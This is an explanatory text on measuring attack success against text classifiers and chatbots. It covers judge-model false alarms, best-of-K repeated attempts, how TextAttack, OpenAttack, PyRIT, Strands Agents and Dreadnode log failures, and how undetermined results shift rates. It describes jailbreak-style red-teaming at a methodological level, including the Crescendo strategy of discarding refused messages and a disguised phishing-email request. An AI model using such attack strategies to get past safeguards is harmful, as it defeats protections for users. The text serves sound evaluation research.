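Suppose 2% of answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful answers and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. That makes 67 reported successes, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Nearly three quarters of the reported successes are false, even though about 95% of the judge's verdicts are correct.

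An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve for the true rate:

α = (R − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 2%.

This correction works badly when successes are rare. If the evaluator estimates the false-alarm rate at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected success rate becomes 3.1%, and at 6% it becomes 0.8%. Estimating the false-alarm rate that precisely requires a large hand-labelled sample.

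Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which also gives the formula for R, constructs a case in which both models have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right on 80% of each model's answers. The reported rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first model and counts more failed attacks on the second as successes.

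Attacks can make the problem worse, since they often produce strange text. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 answers that one judge model had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. The paper reports that judges in such tests do only slightly better than a coin toss on average. They should do better on ordinary answers, most of which are plain refusals, because that judge had already misclassified every harmless answer in the collection, and the main comparison used equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The human labeling rule also favored attackers, since it counted a willing answer as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work.

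### Repeated attempts

Because a chatbot's answers vary, an attacker who fails once can simply ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has a p = 5% chance of working, a paper that makes one attempt per request would report a 5% success rate. For the same model and attack, a paper that counts a request as broken if any of K = 20 attempts works would report 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

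The 64% figure applies if every request has the same 5% chance of being answered on each attempt. If the chatbot instead always answers 5% of the requests and never the others, the rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 20. Other patterns with the same average give 20-attempt rates between 5% and 64%. A single-attempt rate therefore can't be converted into a 20-attempt rate without data on individual requests.

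Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a published comparison. One attack had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first was scored on the best of 392 answers per request and the second on a single answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. In their own test, they put 160 unaltered requests from another study to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that their judge counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks in that study had reached 88% on the same model with a different judge. Repetition alone may therefore explain much of the success credited to the attacks.

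Many of those 160 requests were also harmless, such as one asking how adult websites sell subscriptions. When attacking a classifier, TextAttack skips inputs that already meet the attack's goal, but a chatbot test that keeps harmless requests counts ordinary helpful answers as successful attacks.

Judge errors accumulate with repeated attempts. Suppose a chatbot never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of its refusals at random. After 20 attempts per request, the judge will have flagged at least one refusal for about 64% of requests, so the reported success rate is 64% when the true rate is zero. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that attacks based on heavy sampling, with up to 10,000 attempts per request, benefited disproportionately from false alarms. It recommends collecting several flagged answers for a request before trusting the result.

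### Comparing rates from different tests

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for meaningfully comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, which rules out comparing the result of one attempt with the best of 392. Each rate must also measure that quantity accurately, which requires suitable requests and a judge whose errors don't favour one side. Many published comparisons fail at least one of these conditions, and readers often can't correct them because the papers don't fully describe how they calculated the rates.

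In tests by Wan and colleagues, the choice of evaluator changed which of the two Llama models appeared safer, even though the answers being judged were identical. Attack success rates based on human labels were 4.2% for the first model and 5.0% for the second, too close to separate. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier, but 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI Moderation. Large differences are more reliable. A second attack, which modifies the model's internals, was far more successful than the first under all eight evaluators, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

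A success rate of zero needs the same caution. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 independent prompts, the size of one widely used test set. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 would pass without a failure only about 0.5% of the time, but a model that does so once in 1,000 prompts would pass 59% of the time. A clean result is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. Kaur also notes that a high success rate may not help to distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, since an attack could work on 90% of attempts against both.

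### What carries over from sentiment models

Attack success rates on earlier classifiers can't be compared with the results reported for current chatbots. TextFooler's 85% success rate against BERT on long film reviews comes from a separate search for each review, whereas the typing-error tests on chatbots make random changes and report the net fall in accuracy. A loss of 6 points in such a test doesn't show that a chatbot would resist a search for changes that fool it. *PromptRobust* offers the closest comparison because it ran the same attacks as the earlier work, but it altered the instruction rather than the text to be classified, and its models date from 2023. The earlier methods apply directly when a language model is used as a classifier.

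As with text classifiers, the measured success of attacks on chatbots depends on what counts as a success. For sentiment models, the result depended mostly on the similarity threshold and the human check on meaning. In accuracy tests on chatbots, the equivalent check is whether the altered question still has the same answer. Questions with misspelled numbers fail this check. Automatic checks are as fallible for chatbots as sentence encoders were for sentiment models.

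For harmful requests, constraints on the input largely lose their purpose. Someone who wants a forbidden answer has no reason to keep a prompt close to an original, just as a spammer can write a new advertisement. Evaluators compare the answer with what the attacker wanted, so a word-similarity threshold of 0.9 has no role. The judge's false-alarm rate replaces it as the setting that can change the result most.

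## How failed attacks and their reasons are recorded

An attack can fail because the model keeps its prediction after every allowed change, which is evidence that the model is robust to those changes. It can also fail because it had no changes to try or ran out of queries, which doesn't show whether the model is robust. Success rates count all these failures the same way, and many of the logs they are calculated from don't distinguish between them.

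### Whose failure it is

Attack libraries such as TextAttack use "failure" to mean an attack that didn't work, while CheckList, a tool that tests language models with simple, systematic changes to their inputs, uses it to mean a mistake by the model. If changing "isn't" to "is not" turns a positive prediction negative, TextAttack records a success and CheckList records a failure.

CheckList reports a failure rate, which is the share of test cases that the model fails. In an invariance test, the model fails if a harmless change alters its prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The failure rate can therefore differ from the attack success rate for the same changes. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly, and one fixed change to each review flips 8 of those 80 predictions and 4 of the other 20. CheckList's failure rate is 12/100, or 12%. TextAttack skips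 the 20 reviews that the model already got wrong, so its success rate is 8/80, or 10%. With two labels, the four extra flips correct the model's answers, but an invariance test still counts them as failures.

The word "failed" is also confusing in toolkits for attacking chatbots and agents (chatbots that can use tools). Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that builds and tests agents, describes a "failed_cases" list that contains only the attacks that worked. In Dreadnode's toolkit for attacking AI models, "failed_trials" are trials that crashed.

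| Tool | What "failed" means |
|---|---|
| TextAttack | The attack didn't work |
| CheckList | The model made a mistake |
| Strands Agents | The attack worked |
| Dreadnode | The trial crashed |

Anyone who combines logs from two of these tools has to translate the labels first.

### What TextAttack keeps

TextAttack gives each text it evaluates one of the four statuses in its *GoalFunctionResult class*. When an attack ends, the current code converts the status into a result class.

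| Status | Meaning | Result class |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | The altered text meets the goal | SuccessfulAttackResult |
| Searching | The text doesn't meet the goal yet | FailedAttackResult |
| Maximizing | The goal is to raise the score as far as possible, with no fixed finish | MaximizedAttackResult |
| Skipped | The original text already meets the goal | SkippedAttackResult |

TextAttack assigns the "skipped" status before the search begins. The other three statuses describe the text that the search returns. A finished attack can still have the status "searching", which is described in the code as "in process of searching for a success". This status doesn't record why the search stopped.

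An attack with the maximizing status can't end as a failure. TextAttack's *Attack Result API Reference* describes a maximized result as "the result of a successful attack", and the progress display counts it as a success. An attack that barely raised the score presumably counts the same as one that raised it a lot. The setting is off by default, so it doesn't affect ordinary attacks on sentiment classifiers.

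For both the original text and the final one, TextAttack stores the text, the model's output, the status, the score, the number of queries so far and the correct label. Take the failed run on "A charming film with a clever script", in which the filters allowed only close synonyms. The record would look like this:

| Field | Original text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A charming film with a clever script | A charming movie with a smart script |
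| Output | 94% positive | 89% positive |
| Score | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Correct label | Positive | Positive |
| Status | Searching | Searching |
| Queries | 1 | 10 |

The published TextFooler algorithm took 13 queries on this review. TextAttack's version needs three fewer because it leaves out stopwords when it ranks words. It also keeps the final text after a failure, whereas the published algorithm returns nothing. With the final text, a researcher can see whether the attack came close, as it would have with a final score of 0.49 but not 0.11.

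The record has no field for why the attack stopped. TextAttack also deletes some of the working data attached to the two texts, to save memory.

### Different causes under one label

Two more runs on the same review show what the label "failed" can leave out. In the first, the limit on word distance is so strict that no substitute passes. The attack makes one query for the original and four to rank the words, finds nothing to try and returns the original review. TextAttack records a failure with 5 queries and a score of 0.06.

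In the second case, the filters allow the same close synonyms, but the attack is limited to seven queries. It uses five on the original review and the four deletions, which leaves two to test "delightful" and "lovely". Neither word lowers the probability of "positive", so the attack again returns the original review. TextAttack records a failure with 7 queries and a score of 0.06.

These failures need different remedies. The run with no substitutes needs looser filters or a longer synonym list, and the run with a budget of seven needs more queries. The 10-query run had already tried every substitute in its search, so more queries wouldn't have helped, but a better search method might have.

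TextAttack has some of the missing information while the attack is running. According to its reference for goal functions, each batch of queries returns the results and a flag for whether the budget has ended the search. The search method uses the flag to stop, but the result object has no field for it. TextAttack also records which candidates passed the constraints, then clears this record after each attack. The record has only "true" or "false" for each candidate, so it wouldn't show which constraint rejected a word.

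The causes of failure can become indistinguishable even earlier, while the attack is ranking words. PWWS ranks each word partly by the effect of its best substitute. TextAttack's code sets this effect to zero for a word with no valid substitute, and also for every word the attack hasn't reached if the budget runs out during the ranking. After that, the zero doesn't show whether a word can't be replaced or was never checked.

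An attack can also run out of its query budget before it tests any swap. On a long review with 150 words open to change, TextFooler uses up a budget of 100 queries while it is still ranking the words. Such a failure doesn't show whether the model resists synonym swaps. TextAttack applies the budget to each text separately, and these failures appear only if the user has set a budget.

### OpenAttack's query flag

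For each result, OpenAttack records success and query-budget failure in separate fields. The second field, "Query Exceeded", is true if the user set a query limit and the attack exceeded it. The summary gives the number of inputs flagged this way beside the success rate.

That total can limit the range of success rates possible with a larger budget. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 reviews and OpenAttack flags 25. If the limit stopped all 25 before they succeeded, the other 15 failures ended for other reasons. If the search also involves no randomness, those 15 would fail again with any larger budget, so the success rate without a limit would be between 60% and 85%. TextAttack users who know the budget can estimate the same range by counting the failures that used exactly that many queries.

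OpenAttack doesn't distinguish an attack that had no candidates from one that tried many. It also records less about each failure than TextAttack does. A failed attack returns no altered text, so the record doesn't show how close the attack came to succeeding.

### Working out the likely cause

A researcher can often identify why an attack failed by counting the candidates that pass the filters. The table applies to attacks that rank the words before swapping any.

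| Queries used | Change in score | Candidates that passed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original and the ranking | None | 0 | No substitutes exist, or the filters rejected them all |
| Equal to the budget, all on ranking | None | Unknown | The budget ran out before the first swap |
| Equal to the budget, some on swaps | Any | 1 or more | The budget ran out during the search |
| Below the budget | None | 1 or more | The model resists these swaps, or its probabilities hide their effect |
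| Below the budget | Rises, but not enough | 1 or more | The search ran out of options, though an untested combination might work |

These are only likely causes. An attack can run out of options on its last permitted query, which would look like a budget failure. The fourth row covers both models that the swaps hardly affect and the overconfident models that Raina and colleagues studied. Recalibration would help to tell them apart.

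TextAttack's result objects don't include the number of candidates that passed, so the researcher has to add a counter to the step that filters them. It should count distinct texts, because PWWS looks up the same substitutes once for the ranking and again for the search. A useful log would also include:

- the reason the search stopped, chosen from a fixed list
- the query budget, and whether it ran out during the ranking or during the swaps
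- how many candidates the transformation proposed, and how many each constraint rejected.

Rejection counts depend on the order in which TextAttack applies its constraints, because each constraint checks only the candidates that passed the previous ones. If replacing "fine" with "penalty" breaks both the part-of-speech rule and the similarity threshold, the rejection would be recorded only under whichever constraint ran first. Counting every violation would require running every constraint on every candidate, which takes longer.

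Dreadnode's toolkit already keeps part of this information. It lists trials that it skipped because of constraints as "pruned", apart from those that crashed.

### When the software crashes

The 2024 version of TextAttack's *Attacker Class*, which runs an attack over a whole dataset, has no result class for crashes, so a crash counts as neither a success nor a failure. If an error occurs while TextAttack is attacking texts one at a time, the whole run stops and the user loses the rest of it. Saving a checkpoint after every few texts limits the loss.

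When several attacks run in parallel, a crash is easier to miss. TextAttack logs the error, shuts down the other attacks and returns the results it has so far. A script that calculates the success rate from those results would get a normal-looking number from an incomplete sample. The sample also leaves out attacks that were still running, which are more likely to be slow attacks on long or difficult texts. The number of results should therefore always be compared with the number of texts supplied.

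TextAttack's tool for altering prompts to large language models doesn't record success or failure. In a 2025 copy of the code, it returns each altered prompt with the model's response, and the user has to decide what counts as a success.

### Refusals, errors and unclear verdicts

An attack on a chatbot can have outcomes other than success or failure. Suppose an attacker disguises a request for a phishing email, and the test counts the attack as a success if the chatbot writes the email.

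| What happens | What it shows | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses | The safeguards worked on this attempt | Failure: refusal |
| It explains how to recognize phishing | It gave a harmless answer, perhaps deliberately | Failure: harmless answer |
| It replies with a cake recipe | The attack may have garbled the request | Failure: irrelevant answer |
| The connection times out | Nothing about the model | Technical error |
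| The judge model returns no usable score | Nothing yet | Undetermined |

The first three are all failed attacks, but an irrelevant answer like the cake recipe is weak evidence that the chatbot is safe. A more capable model might understand the garbled request and comply with it. If most failures are irrelevant answers, the attack needs fixing before the results can support conclusions about the safeguards.

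Some failed attacks are hard to classify. For example, a commercial service might block a harmful answer with a separate filter and return an error code. In a test of the whole service, this counts as a successful defence. If a toolkit recorded it as a technical error and excluded it from the attack success rate, the service would look less safe than it is.

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for finding risks in generative AI, records each attack as a success, a failure or undetermined. Undetermined is the default, so an unscored attack isn't counted as a failure by accident. But the label covers both attacks that the judge couldn't decide and attacks that never had a judge.

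Unlike TextAttack, PyRIT also has an optional field for the reason, which takes any text. One tester might write "refused" and another "model declined", and a program that counts reasons would count these separately. Testers who want to compare reasons across runs should agree on a fixed list first. Each record also includes the last response and its score, the number of turns in the conversation and the time it took, so testers can check unclear cases later.

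Strands Agents records an attack as "breached" if it worked, "defended" if it didn't, and "errored" if the result is inconclusive. An error can mean that the agent under attack crashed, that nothing could score the conversation, or that the attacker refused. The attacker is a second language model that writes the messages, and it sometimes declines to play that role. A refusal in the log is therefore evidence of safety only if it came from the model under attack.

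An attack can still succeed after the target refuses. One strategy, Crescendo, discards a refused message and tries another. In the documentation's example, the agent refused twice before the attack succeeded. The report's "blocked" column counts these refusals, but a reader could easily mistake it for the number of attacks the agent stopped.

### How missing verdicts change the rate

Suppose 100 attacks produce 30 successes, 50 failures and 20 undetermined results. The success rate is 30% (30/100) if the evaluator keeps the undetermined results in the denominator, and 37.5% (30/80) if the evaluator leaves them out.

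Using 30% amounts to assuming that all 20 would have failed. Using 37.5% assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the other 80. If all 20 would have succeeded, the rate would be 50%. With S successes, F failures and U undetermined results, the possible range is

S / (S + F + U) to (S + U) / (S + F + U).

Leaving out undetermined results is reasonable if they occurred at random, as when a server goes down for a few minutes, but misleading if they are related to the outcome. For example, a judge model might refuse to score the most harmful answers, so most of the undetermined results would be successes. Long answers are also more likely to time out than short refusals, which would have the same effect.

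Including or excluding undetermined results can also change which model looks safer. If attacks on a second model produce 34 successes, 63 failures and 3 undetermined results, the success rate is 34% with the undetermined results included and 35.1% without them. The first model's rates are 30% and 37.5%, so it looks safer than the second only when undetermined results are included.

Strands Agents leaves errors out of the attack success rate and reports how many it excluded. In an example from its documentation, three of six attacks worked, two failed and one crashed, so the reported rate is 3/5, or 60%. Counting the crash as a defence would give 50%. A user can make that mistake without noticing, because the "passed" field is always true for attacks that error, so a script that counts passes would find three defended attacks instead of two.

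The table of cases can also hide an error. In the same example, one attack strategy failed against a case and the other crashed, so the agent passed only one of the two tests, but the table still lists the case as "ok".

The toolkit's treatment of attacks that end early also slightly biases the reported success rate. When the attacker model refuses partway through, the toolkit records a breach if the messages already sent had worked, and an error otherwise. Suppose 40 attacks run to the end and 10 of them work, while another 10 stop early, 3 of them after a breach. The reported rate excludes the seven errors, so it is 13/43, or 30.2%, compared with 25% for the attacks that ran to the end. Counting all 50 attacks would give 26%, which is a lower limit because the seven might have worked if they had continued.

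Repeating attempts makes each request more likely to have a missing result. If an evaluator tries each request 20 times and 2% of attempts crash at random, about 33% of requests will have at least one missing attempt. Discarding all those requests would also discard many valid attempts, but treating a request with 15 valid attempts like one with 20 would understate the success rate. The log should include the number of valid attempts for each request.

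The best remedy for a technical error is to fix the cause and rerun the attack, as the Strands Agents documentation recommends. The evaluator should rerun only the attacks that ended in a technical error. Rerunning failed attacks as well gives them a second chance to succeed, so the success rate is no longer comparable with one from single attempts.
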